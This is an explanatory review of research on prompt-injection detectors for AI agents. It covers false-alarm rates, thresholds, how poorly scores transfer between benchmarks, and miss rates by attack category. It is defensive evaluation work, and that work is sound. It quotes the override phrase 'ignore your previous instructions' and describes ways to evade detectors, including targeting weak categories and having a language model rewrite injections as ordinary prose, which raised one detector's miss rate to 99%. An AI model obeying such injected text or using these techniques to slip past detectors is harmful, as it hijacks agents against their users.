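| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

The first three detectors had the advantage of training on similar data, so their F1 scores can't be fairly compared with those of the other four. Among those four, the detector with the best score still flagged nearly a third of the harmless prompts from public sources. PromptGuard 2 flagged far fewer, but it caught only 37% of the injections in the ordinary test set.

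Vocabulary seems to cause some of the false alarms. Shire and Kim also tested a simple list of suspicious phrases, which caught 3.5% of the injections in the ordinary test set and flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts. The word-frequency model treats "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" as signs of an injection, and it gave a score of 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking. Shire and Kim could inspect the weights only in this model, so they offer the same explanation for the two language models as a hypothesis. Sentence form also matters, as DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as "act as" a certain character, and 25% of the others.

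The false-alarm rates on these stress sets do not estimate what an operator would see in deployment. That rate depends on how much of the agent's harmless traffic resembles the stress set. If 5% did, DeBERTa-v3's overall false-alarm rate would be 0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 31.4%, or about 2.7%, more than double the 1.2% expected if none did. For an agent that reads security reports all day, the rate could be much closer to 31%.

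The test also used single English prompts rather than the tool outputs an agent reads. Shire and Kim approximated tool output in one way, by wrapping harmless prompts in JSON, which tools often return. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 72% of the wrapped prompts, but these came from the stress set, so the wrapping accounts for only part of that figure.

Precision falls with the base rate even without any unusual text. Shire and Kim calculated it for their two language models, using the threshold that had given each the best F1 on validation data:

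| Harmless items per injection | 90:10 | 99:1 | 999:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.893 | 0.431 | 0.070 |
| DistilBERT | 0.813 | 0.284 | 0.038 |

By Bayes' formula, the DeBERTa-v3 row's precision of 0.070 implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, roughly the detector's rate on ordinary prompts. That precision therefore leaves out the extra false alarms that security-related text would cause. Even if the detector caught every attack, its F1 at that precision could be no higher than 0.13, compared with the 0.988 it scored.

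### Why a different threshold did not solve it

An operator would naturally raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on the three detectors they had trained, repeating the training five times with different random starting points. No detector reached an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the harmless public prompts. With F1 kept at 0.95, the lowest false-alarm rates on those prompts averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word-frequency model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

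This is because DeBERTa-v3 gave few of the harmless stress prompts middling scores. In one training run, 32% of them scored 0.9 or more and 63% scored 0.1 or less. A threshold high enough to let the high-scoring prompts through would also let many attacks through. DistilBERT could meet the 10% target over the whole stress set, but only with a threshold chosen by looking at the test labels, and it then caught only 79% of attacks. Shire and Kim acknowledge that the 10% target is lenient.

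When Shire and Kim added 419 harmless, security-related examples to the training set, DeBERTa-v3's false-alarm rate on the prompts written for the test fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the public prompts, it went from 31.4% to 31.0%, a change well within the noise. The added examples resembled the written prompts, so a developer who tested only on those prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples that resembled the public prompts, which might have worked better.

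This result is a reason for caution about NotInject, an earlier test of over-flagging that *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced. Its developers found words that appear much more often in injections than in ordinary prompts, then had language models write harmless sentences around them. The set has 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives results for several general safety classifiers. Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339. By the rule of three, that puts LLaDA-Guard's false-alarm rate below about 0.9%, but only for machine-written sentences of this kind. A classifier that is poor at recognising injections can also do well on NotInject, since the set contains no attacks.

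### How false alarms add up

An agent's work involves many checks, and each one is a chance for a false alarm. If each check of a harmless item has a false-alarm probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N checks is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-alarm rate for auto mode's gate. At that rate, a session with 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

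The checks in a session are probably not independent, because the actions resemble one another. A gate that wrongly blocks one command will probably block it again when the agent repeats it. False alarms would then cluster, so more sessions would have none and some would have several. The average would still be 0.8 per session, because it equals Np whether or not the checks are independent.

The same arithmetic applies within a single document if a detector reads it in pieces. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) presents DeFuse, a detector for injections that stay inactive until a later event, such as the user saying "thanks". DeFuse scores overlapping 15-word windows, each starting five words after the previous one, and flags the document if any window reaches the threshold. A 2,000-word document in the test had 402 windows once it contained an injection.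 With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, the formula gives a 98% chance of flagging a harmless document with that many windows.

The formula comes close to what Szczepaniak and colleagues measured, even though neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words and so are not independent. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, DeFuse flagged 31% of harmless 100-word documents (18 windows each), 86% of 500-word documents (98 windows) and every 2,000-word document (398 windows). With a rate of 2% per window, the formula gives 30%, 86% and almost 100%. The 2% is a fitted figure that absorbs some of the overlap, but the match shows that a document's length can determine whether the detector flags it.

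To hold the false-alarm rate for a whole document at α, the operator needs a stricter rate for each window:

rate per window = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For a 5% rate on a document with 398 windows, this is about 0.013% per window. On 2,000-word documents, DeFuse still caught 97% of the attacks with a threshold strict enough to flag no harmless document in the test, though the attacks came from the same generator as its training data. But a threshold that works for one document length can fail for another. When Szczepaniak and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on emails and then applied it to full-length government reports, DeFuse flagged 84% of the harmless reports.

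*PIShield* (2025) reports that three detectors with other designs, DataSentinel, AttentionTracker and TaskTracker, also have extremely high false-alarm rates on two collections of long harmless texts. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing detector, so it needs independent confirmation.

### How false alarms turn into misses

False alarms affect safety as well as convenience, because operators usually respond to them in ways that let more attacks through.

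One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the detection threshold. Jacob and colleagues argue that deployable detectors need very low false-alarm rates, especially if a model provider screens all its traffic, much of which is ordinary chatbot conversation that almost never contains an injection. They doubt that any provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. At its default threshold, Meta's PromptGuard wrongly blocked roughly that share on their benchmark and caught 23% of attacks. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to 1% cut the catch rate to 13%.

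Their own detector, PromptShield, did much better but had the same trade-off. In the table below, the first two columns show their results, and the others are calculated from those results for 100,000 outputs, 100 of which are attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 12 | 500 | 15% |
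| 0.1% | 65.3% | 35 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 52 | 50 | 49% |

An operator who wanted about half of all alarms to be real would have to accept ten times as many missed attacks. A safety argument based on the 5% miss rate in the first row would be wrong for a detector running at the setting in the last row. The true increase in missed attacks may be larger, because Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on their evaluation data. They say they should have used separate validation data.

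The other response is to keep the threshold and stop paying attention to the alarms. When Axelsson wrote, nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, mills and large ships. He inferred that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was false half the time. He also repeated advice for intruders, which he traced to 1948, to defeat an alarm during a site's normal operation, when staff who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax about a real one.

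Reviewers who dismiss real alarms add to the detector's misses, just as stage 2 of auto mode's gate adds to those of stage 1. If the detector misses 5% of attacks and reviewers dismiss half of the real alarms, 52.5% of attacks get through. The 50% dismissal rate is invented, but even at 10%, reviewers would let through almost twice as many attacks as the detector misses. If an operator switches the detector off, its coverage falls to zero and its measured miss rate no longer indicates how many attacks get through.

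### When a false alarm costs little

This argument is strongest when a false alarm blocks something permanently or takes up a person's time. Jacob and colleagues assume that the system refuses a flagged query. Shire and Kim assume a gateway that blocks flagged text, and point out that such a block is final, whereas a user can sometimes get past a model's own refusal by rephrasing the request. If a false alarm stops an agent partway through a task, the user may lose the whole task, so tests on agents also count the tasks that a defence blocks.

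In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a block usually leads the agent to try another way, and a flag from the injection detector only adds a warning. At 0.8 false alarms per 200 actions, false alarms cause less than one retry per session on average. Low precision does little harm here, so the operator can set a threshold that flags more actions and misses fewer attacks.

A second check can make it practical to set a loose threshold on the first detector. Akinrele and Gowda discuss classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a more expensive model or to a person. In the example with 100,000 outputs, the first detector flags 1,094, of which 95 are attacks, so the base rate for the second check is 8.7% instead of 0.1%. If the second check also caught 95% of attacks with 1% false alarms, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 90 attacks and ten harmless outputs would remain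 flagged. Precision would rise to 90%, but the combined miss rate would rise from 5% to almost 10%. The errors may again not be independent, since text about security that fools one classifier may well fool the other. The second check would then remove fewer false alarms than in this example.

An agent does not tire of warnings as a person does, but a false one may lead it to disregard a harmless file that the user needed it to read. An operator may choose warnings to make false alarms less disruptive, but the agent still reads the flagged text, so the operator can't count every flagged attack as stopped.

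## Fifteen detectors tested on agents' own tool outputs

PIDS-Bench consisted of single prompts, but an agent's detector mostly scans tool outputs, such as bank records, calendar entries and product listings. Teams often choose a detector by its scores on public benchmarks. Liu tested whether those scores predict how well a detector works on tool outputs, using fifteen detectors with downloadable weights, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

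Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (November 2025) compared ten detectors and found that only PIGuard, the successor to InjecGuard, did well on both emails and tables. WashU, one of the universities behind PIGuard, then announced in *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* (2026) that it had taken the "top spot". The attacks in the comparison came from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides injections in emails, tables, code and other documents. PIGuard also came first on BIPIA in Liu's tests, where it caught 95.1% of injections at a 1% false-alarm rate. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught only 2.1% of injections in tool outputs from the agent benchmark AgentDojo.

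### How Liu built the test sets

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains simulated email, chat, travel and banking applications and 97 tasks for an agent to carry out in them. Each task includes a sequence of tool calls that solves it. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, also includes correct tool calls for its tasks.

Liu ran the stored calls without a language model and collected the tools' outputs. Nobody had planted an attack yet, so every output was harmless and needed no human label.

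Liu then planted the attacks. AgentDojo marks places in its data where an outsider could realistically write, such as an email in the user's inbox, and supplies attack templates to put there. Liu used three of these templates. For τ-bench, Liu inserted attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, into product names. Finally, Liu reran the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

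This comparison corrected an error in Liu's first attempt, which had searched each output for the exact attack text. AgentDojo converts tool outputs to YAML, a format for structured data, and the conversion changes the line breaks in multi-line attacks. The search therefore labelled every output containing one of AgentDojo's standard attacks as harmless. Any detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

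### Detection rates from one benchmark to the next

For each benchmark, Liu set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless text. The table shows the share of injections that each of six detectors caught at these thresholds.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% |
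| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% |

Prismor missed 28% of injections on AgentDojo but 85% on τ-bench, so an operator who tested it only on AgentDojo would expect far fewer misses than it had on τ-bench. Sheltron missed a larger share on AgentDojo than on τ-bench.

Liu summarised such changes with Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of detectors and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

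correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, the correlation for detection was 0.01, which means about 53 pairs kept their order and 52 reversed it, so BIPIA results predicted the better detector on AgentDojo about as well as chance. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.28, or about 67 pairs in the same order. With so few detectors, a correlation must exceed about 0.38 to be statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the rankings transfer weakly between benchmarks or not at all.

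The detectors' rankings on false alarms were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than their rankings on detection. When Liu ranked the detectors by how much harmless tool output they flagged at their default thresholds, the correlation between the benchmarks was 0.67, which means about 88 pairs of detectors were in the same order on both. The difference from detection may be partly due to measurement, because a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold uses all the harmless outputs, while a 1% threshold depends on the few that score highest.

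Liu also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, as a detector. It caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu attributes the wide interval to a few harmless outputs with high scores, and two may be enough. The matched set has 585 harmless outputs, apparently 195 different ones counted three times each, once for each attack template. A 1% limit allows five false alarms, so a detector could flag one of the different outputs but not two. The score of the second-highest harmless output would then determine how many attacks the detector catches. This would matter most for detectors that give very high scores to a few harmless outputs.

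PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections at this threshold, with an interval of 0.0% to 4.4%, so its result is poor even allowing for sampling error. This threshold is much stricter than PIGuard's default, and high enough to pass messages such as "Password updated." At the default threshold, which an operator would get on installing it, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the same injections and flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs.

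The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran detectors inside working agents on AgentDojo. With an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B, five kinds of fixed attack succeeded 33.3% of the time on average without a defence, 10.3% with Meta's PromptGuard and 3.3% with PIGuard. At Liu's 1% threshold, by contrast, PIGuard was far behind the Meta detector. *PIPETTE* measured attack success without holding the detectors to a common false-alarm rate, so a detector that flags more of everything had an advantage.

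### False alarms counted as blocked tasks

Because Liu replayed complete tasks, the study can estimate how many tasks false alarms would interrupt. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. If each flag halted its task, ProtectAI v2 would stop 69.1% of the 97 tasks, none of which contained an attack. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of outputs and would stop 59.8% of tasks. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% and would stop 3.1%, while Horizon-Labs flagged nothing. The share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of outputs flagged because one flag is enough to stop a task.

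Tests on ordinary text would not have revealed the high false-alarm rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the harmless outputs from τ-bench. The structure of the outputs seems to cause many of the false alarms. When Liu removed the YAML field names, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a label that identifies where a text came from. Labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

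These changes take an operator almost no effort, but they did not fix detection at strict thresholds. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The number of blocked tasks also depends on what the system does after a detector flags an output. In the tests by He and colleagues, the system discarded the flagged output and the agent carried on. On the 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks, the Qwen agent completed 61.9% without a defence and 63.9% with PIGuard. An agent built on Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% without PIGuard and 35.1% with it. Both changes are much smaller than the loss of 59.8% of tasks in Liu's projection.

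If PIGuard flagged something in the same 58 tasks as in Liu's replay, the Qwen agent must have completed at least 23 of them anyway. That is plausible because an agent can often finish a task without the dropped output. For example, the password has already changed by the time a tool returns "Password updated." The agents may also have made different tool calls from the stored ones, and PIGuard may have run at a different threshold. Liu's figure therefore estimates how often PIGuard would interrupt tasks if every flag halted the agent. An operator whose system only drops flagged text should expect to lose fewer tasks.

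Dropping flagged text reduces task completion more when there are attacks, because the flagged output may also contain data the agent needs for the task. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed an average of 44.5% of user tasks without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard.

### What the detectors had trained on

Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had published enough of their training data for Liu to audit it. PIGuard's data included 1,116 whole emails, tables and code answers from BIPIA, some with attacks inserted. BIPIA splits its attacks into training and test halves. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, and none from the test half.

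PIGuard's developers followed standard practice, and the 95.1% covers only attacks from the test half. Including the training half would have raised it to 97.9%. But the two halves came from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of documents. PIGuard had also trained on 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. Its score therefore measures how well it recognises new examples of a familiar kind of attack in familiar contexts. The contamination column on Mozilla's documentation page *PIGuard* has a warning beside the NotInject score but is blank beside the BIPIA scores.

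Another weakness of the Mozilla.ai comparison was that its attacks were inside emails and tables, but its harmless examples were prompts from a separate collection, WildGuardMix, so it could not show how often a detector would flag a harmless email or table. PIGuard's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about a quarter of those harmless prompts. In Liu's test, PIGuard flagged 0.2% of BIPIA's clean documents at its default threshold.

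Mozilla.ai's results also show that a detector's performance can fail to transfer within one benchmark. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails, where its F1 score of 0.87 was slightly higher than PIGuard's, but only 2% of the attacks in tables.

Liu could also test whether training on an attack's exact words helps a detector, because PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs that carried one of the other nine, so training on the wording gave no visible advantage. The nine attacks would account for only about 85 outputs if Liu used all 62 equally often, so the second figure is uncertain by at least ten percentage points either way, and the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

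Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation because it trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu's audit of its five public training sets found no attack text from any of the benchmarks. Prismor also fits. It trained on two collections of prompts, and AgentDojo's attacks address the model directly, as a malicious prompt would, with phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions". Prismor missed most of the attacks inside τ-bench's product names, which look less like prompts. Liu did not retrain any detector on inputs of another form, which would have tested the explanation directly.

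Two other studies support parts of this. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of language models, using 18 datasets of malicious prompts. Testing on unseen examples from the training datasets, the usual practice, overstated the classifiers' ROC AUC by 8.4 percentage points compared with testing on a dataset left out of training entirely. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave detectors the same web pages in several formats. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector built for web pages, had an F1 score of 98.3 out of 100 on HTML and about 93 on two simpler versions of the pages, although both contained the full injection.

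### Attack goals

BIPIA divides its attacks into five groups by the kind of instruction they contain, and Liu measured detection in each group at a 1% false-alarm rate. Task-irrelevant injections, which are instructions to do something harmless and unrelated to the user's request, were the hardest to detect. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA data, caught 93%. The first version of Prompt Guard was next at 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%.

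The detectors' results differed on the remaining groups. Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant injections and 88% of targeted ones, but only 16% of what BIPIA calls active code attacks. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that Liu used as a judge, caught 61% of active code attacks but 1% of task-relevant injections.

Missed task-irrelevant injections may do little damage beyond spoiling the agent's answer, because the requests are harmless. But a low catch rate for them suggests that these detectors respond to signs of malice or familiar phrases, not to any instruction that appears where none belongs. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, found a related weakness in detectors, which largely failed on attacks that contained no explicit instructions.

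An injection is by definition a request for something the user did not ask for, so Liu gave the user's request to two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and asked whether the tool output tried to make the assistant do anything else. Even with the request, the models caught only between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. Liu tried only one prompt, which was about actions and included an instruction not to flag ordinary requests between people. This wording may explain why Qwen missed nearly all the task-relevant injections.

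Sheltron performed worse when the request was added to its input. Its catch rate on AgentDojo at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and its false-alarm rate on τ-bench at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Liu notes that Sheltron's developers do not document this use, so the detector may never have been trained on such input.

### Limits of the study

Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy, synthetic records, while real tools return long web pages, error messages and half-broken files. The tests also replayed only correct calls, so they left out whatever an agent reads after a wrong one. Removing field names alone cut PIGuard's false alarms by two-thirds, so the absolute rates could be very different in deployment. Liu expects two results to hold up better because they appeared on both benchmarks: the same detectors flagged too much tool output, and the two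 built for agents performed best.

Liu chose both the attacks for τ-bench and where to put them. Placing them in customer reviews or sellers' messages might have favoured other detectors. The attacks were also fixed, so even Horizon-Labs' perfect score on τ-bench is only an upper bound.

Detectors also differed in how much of each output they could read. Liu followed the developers' instructions, under which PIGuard and Prismor read only about the first 512 tokens (word fragments), while Horizon-Labs reads up to 2,048. An injection past the limit would count as a miss even though the classifier never received it. An operator could reduce such misses by splitting long outputs. Truncation alone is unlikely to explain why Prismor caught only 15.2% of injections on τ-bench, since PIGuard caught 52.7% there with a similar limit.

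The study omits commercial detectors, which many companies use through an API, so it doesn't show whether their scores transfer any better. It is a single-author preprint, posted on 2 October 2026, and nobody appears to have replicated it yet. Liu used the AI assistant Claude to write the analysis code, run the experiments and draft the paper. Liu has published the scripts and the detectors' scores, so other researchers can check the calculations without rerunning the detectors, and operators can adapt the replay method to their own agents' tools.

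## Miss rates by category of attack

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 attacks. Of these, 900 use a familiar phrase such as "ignore your previous instructions", and the detector misses nine (1%). The other 100 read like ordinary requests from a colleague, and it misses 60 (60%). The developer reports an overall miss rate of 6.9% (69/1,000). An attacker who learns of the difference will write only the second kind and get past the detector 60% of the time.

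An overall miss rate is an average of the category rates, weighted by the test set's mix:

overall miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Here mᵢ is the miss rate in category i, and wᵢ is that category's share of the attacks. Attackers determine these shares in deployment, so the overall miss rate there could be anywhere from 1% to 60%. Because the developer sets the shares in the test, it could also lower the reported miss rate without changing the detector. Adding another 1,000 attacks with familiar phrases would lower it to 4% (79/2,000).

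Many attackers won't know a detector's weak spots. If they wrote one injection in five as an ordinary request, the miss rate would be 12.8%. But anyone can download the detectors Liu tested and try attacks on them in private, so an operator can't assume attackers don't know the weak spots.

### Where the mix comes from

Test sets easily become lopsided, because automated tools that search for working injections tend to reuse whatever succeeded before. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how He and colleagues compared two such tools on a small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then attacked it in three ways that were new to it. At worst, the attacks hijacked the model trained on PISmith's collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the one trained on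 RL-Hammer's in 11. The gap could be chance with so few tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers suspect that PISmith's larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in new words. Such repeats in a test set would give a few techniques nearly all the weight.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a defence for agents that connect to tools through a common standard, and it gives enough detail to reweight the overall miss rates. One configuration missed 47% of 1,780 attacks labelled "semantic", 40% of 1,116 "tool poisoning" attacks, 16% of 158 "prompt injections" and 8% of 424 exfiltration attempts. Its overall miss rate was 39%, but it would be 28% if the four categories counted equally. A second configuration missed between 2% and 7% in each category, so reweighting could not move its overall rate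 of 5% outside that range. It also raised 178 false alarms, compared with 92 for the first.

### Seven categories at one threshold

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on attacks unlike the data used to choose their thresholds. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts and used it in every later test. An operator who chose a threshold on a public benchmark before deploying a detector would do much the same.

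The later tests included injections from BIPIA, which Biswas added to the end of emails and tables. Two categories, scams and misinformation, insert harmful content. The other five, which Biswas calls hijacks, change the form of the model's answer, for example by making it reply in emoji or another language. The table gives the miss rates of two of the detectors, with 30 attacks in each category.

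| Category | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 10% | 80% |
| Scams | 33% | 50% |
| Reply in emoji | 53% | 73% |
| Reply in reversed text | 63% | 57% |
| Reply in an encoding such as Base64 | 73% | 57% |
| Reply in a cipher | 73% | 70% |
| Reply in another language | 83% | 90% |
| All 210 attacks | 56% | 68% |

A separate experiment may explain why Prompt Guard 2 did so much better on misinformation than on translation. Biswas tested instructions with harmful and harmless wording, both alone and inside documents. The detector's average score for harmful instructions was 0.105 alone and 0.072 inside documents. For harmless ones, it was 0.001 alone and 0.005 inside documents. The detector seems to respond mainly to harmful content, which fits the differences by attack goal in Liu's study.

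The thresholds did not keep false alarms at 1% on the new material. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.5% of the clean BIPIA documents and ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7%. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 31% of the hijacks, a smaller share than of the clean documents, so its miss rates by category are weak evidence of which attacks it can detect. When Biswas reset Prompt Guard 2's threshold to flag 1% of the clean documents, it missed 68% of the attacks with harmful content and 96% of the hijacks. Its 10% miss rate for misinformation was measured at the original threshold, where it flagged 14.5% of clean documents. The injected documents were short, with a median of 19 tokens, so these rates may not apply to long tool outputs.

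### Misses with very low scores

Biswas also measured how low the missed attacks scored. A detector's score p is its estimated probability that a text is an attack, and Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 − p over the M attacks that the detector missed:

severity = (1/M) × Σ(1 − pᵢ)

A missed attack with a score of 0.002 contributes 0.998 to this average. In every test with at least ten misses, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00, although miss rates across the tests ranged from 1% to 97%.

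The thresholds guarantee part of that result. A missed attack scores below the threshold t, so its severity can't fall below 1 − t. With a threshold of 0.004, Prompt Guard 2's severity had to be at least 0.996, and on the hijacks it was 0.998. Biswas acknowledges this minimum and adds that missed attacks scored, on average, between a thirtieth and half of the threshold.

Sending uncertain cases to a second check does not catch attacks with low scores. A reviewer who looks only at texts that score between 0.3 and 0.7 would see none of these misses. The operator could extend the review to much lower scores, but Prompt Guard 2's ROC AUC on the hijacks was 0.625, where 0.5 is chance, so a range wide enough to include most of the missed attacks would also include a large share of the clean documents.

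A lower threshold can sometimes catch even high-severity misses, though. Biswas also used the language model Qwen2.5-7B as a detector. It missed 80.5% of the hijacks with a severity of 1.000, but its ROC AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents. Most hijacks scored higher than most clean documents, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hijacks. An operator needs both the severity and the ROC AUC to know whether lowering the threshold would help.

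Like an overall miss rate, a calibration score is an average, so it can hide confident misses. About one in ten of the texts that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.1 are attacks. Prompt Guard 2's calibration error was only 0.062 on the documents with scams and misinformation, but it was 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test had 60 attacks and 778 clean documents, so a detector that gave every text a score of 0 would have had an error of only 0.072 (60/838).

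An attacker can also lower the scores on purpose. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections as ordinary prose and kept whichever version of each scored lowest. Prompt Guard 2's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, which left almost no difference between categories. But the rewritten attacks were less effective, and the share that worked on a small language model fell from 38% to 15%.

### What 30 attacks can show

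Miss rates for a category are imprecise when they are based on few attacks. Prompt Guard 2 missed three of 30 misinformation attacks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 3% to 26% for its true miss rate. It missed 25 of 30 translation attacks, which gives an interval of 66% to 93%. These intervals are far apart, so the detector very probably does miss a larger share of translation attacks than of misinformation attacks.

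The evidence that translation is the worst of the hijack categories is much weaker. If Prompt Guard 2's true miss rate were 69% in all five, chance would produce differences at least as large as those in the table about 12% of the time. The 30 attacks in each category may also not be fully independent. BIPIA's training half has only 75 text attacks across all its categories, so Biswas's 210 probably place the same instruction in several documents.

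Some published categories are far smaller. The study of the layered defence has one category with a single attack, which the defence missed, for a miss rate of 100% and a Wilson interval from 21% to 100%. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports 99.4% recall on 311 malicious instructions, but its detector correctly labelled only one of six "suspicious" records, with an interval from 3% to 56%. The paper calls this estimate too noisy to support a strong claim. In four of the five errors, the detector was too cautious and labelled the record malicious.

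The worst category in a long table looks bad partly by chance. Suppose a detector truly misses 10% of attacks in each of 20 categories, and a developer tests 30 attacks per category. The chance that a given category shows six or more misses, at least twice the true rate, is 7.3%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

1 − (1 − 0.073)²⁰ ≈ 78%

There is also a 58% chance that at least one category has no misses. A developer who retrained the detector on the category that looked worst and tested it again would probably find an improvement even if the retraining had no effect.

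The Bonferroni correction allows for this by widening each interval. With k categories, it replaces each 95% interval with one at the level 1 − 0.05/k. Each interval then has at most a 0.05/k chance of missing its true value, so the chance that at least one of the k intervals misses is at most 5%, whether or not the categories are independent. For seven categories, each interval is at the 99.3% level, and the 1.96 in the Wilson calculation becomes 2.69. Prompt Guard 2's intervals widen to 2% to 33% for misinformation and 59% to 95% for translation, which still don't overlap. Its interval for emoji replies, 31% to 75%, overlaps the one for translation.

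A more direct check on a suspicious category is to test it again with new attacks. This estimates its miss rate without the bias that comes from picking the category for its high miss rate in the first test.

Developers can also decide in advance how many attacks each category needs. To estimate a miss rate p to within a margin d on either side, the number is roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

If the miss rate is near 10%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes 138 attacks per category. Only six of the 659 records in the test above were "suspicious", so collecting 138 of them in their natural proportion would take a test set of about 15,000. Fixing the number of attacks in each category requires fewer records, and the operator can apply any weights afterwards.

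Under the rule of three, a developer needs 300 test attacks with no misses to show that a detector's miss rate is below 1% in one category. To make that claim for seven categories at once with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 490 attacks with no misses in each category, or roughly 3,400 in all.

### Choosing the categories

A developer can group the same attacks by technique, goal, language, channel (such as email or web page) or severity of harm. Every injection has all five properties. If each property had five groups, there would be 3,125 combinations, and testing 30 attacks per combination would take almost 94,000 attacks, so most tests have to group attacks by only one or two properties.

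One way to choose is by who controls each property. Attackers can pick the technique and the language, so the worst category matters most for those two. The agent's tools limit the channel, so an operator whose agent cannot read email can give the email category no weight. The goal largely determines how much harm a successful attack does.

Many test sets take their category labels from the collections that supplied their attacks. This was the case in the study of the layered defence, where the categories mix a goal (data exfiltration) with broader types of attack. A difference in miss rate between two of these categories may partly reflect how each collection's developers wrote their attacks.

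Developers also have to decide what counts as an attack. Biswas left out the BIPIA categories that insert harmless tasks, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. This brings the test closer to what an operator would want to stop. Liu kept those categories, which follows the definition of prompt injection more closely.

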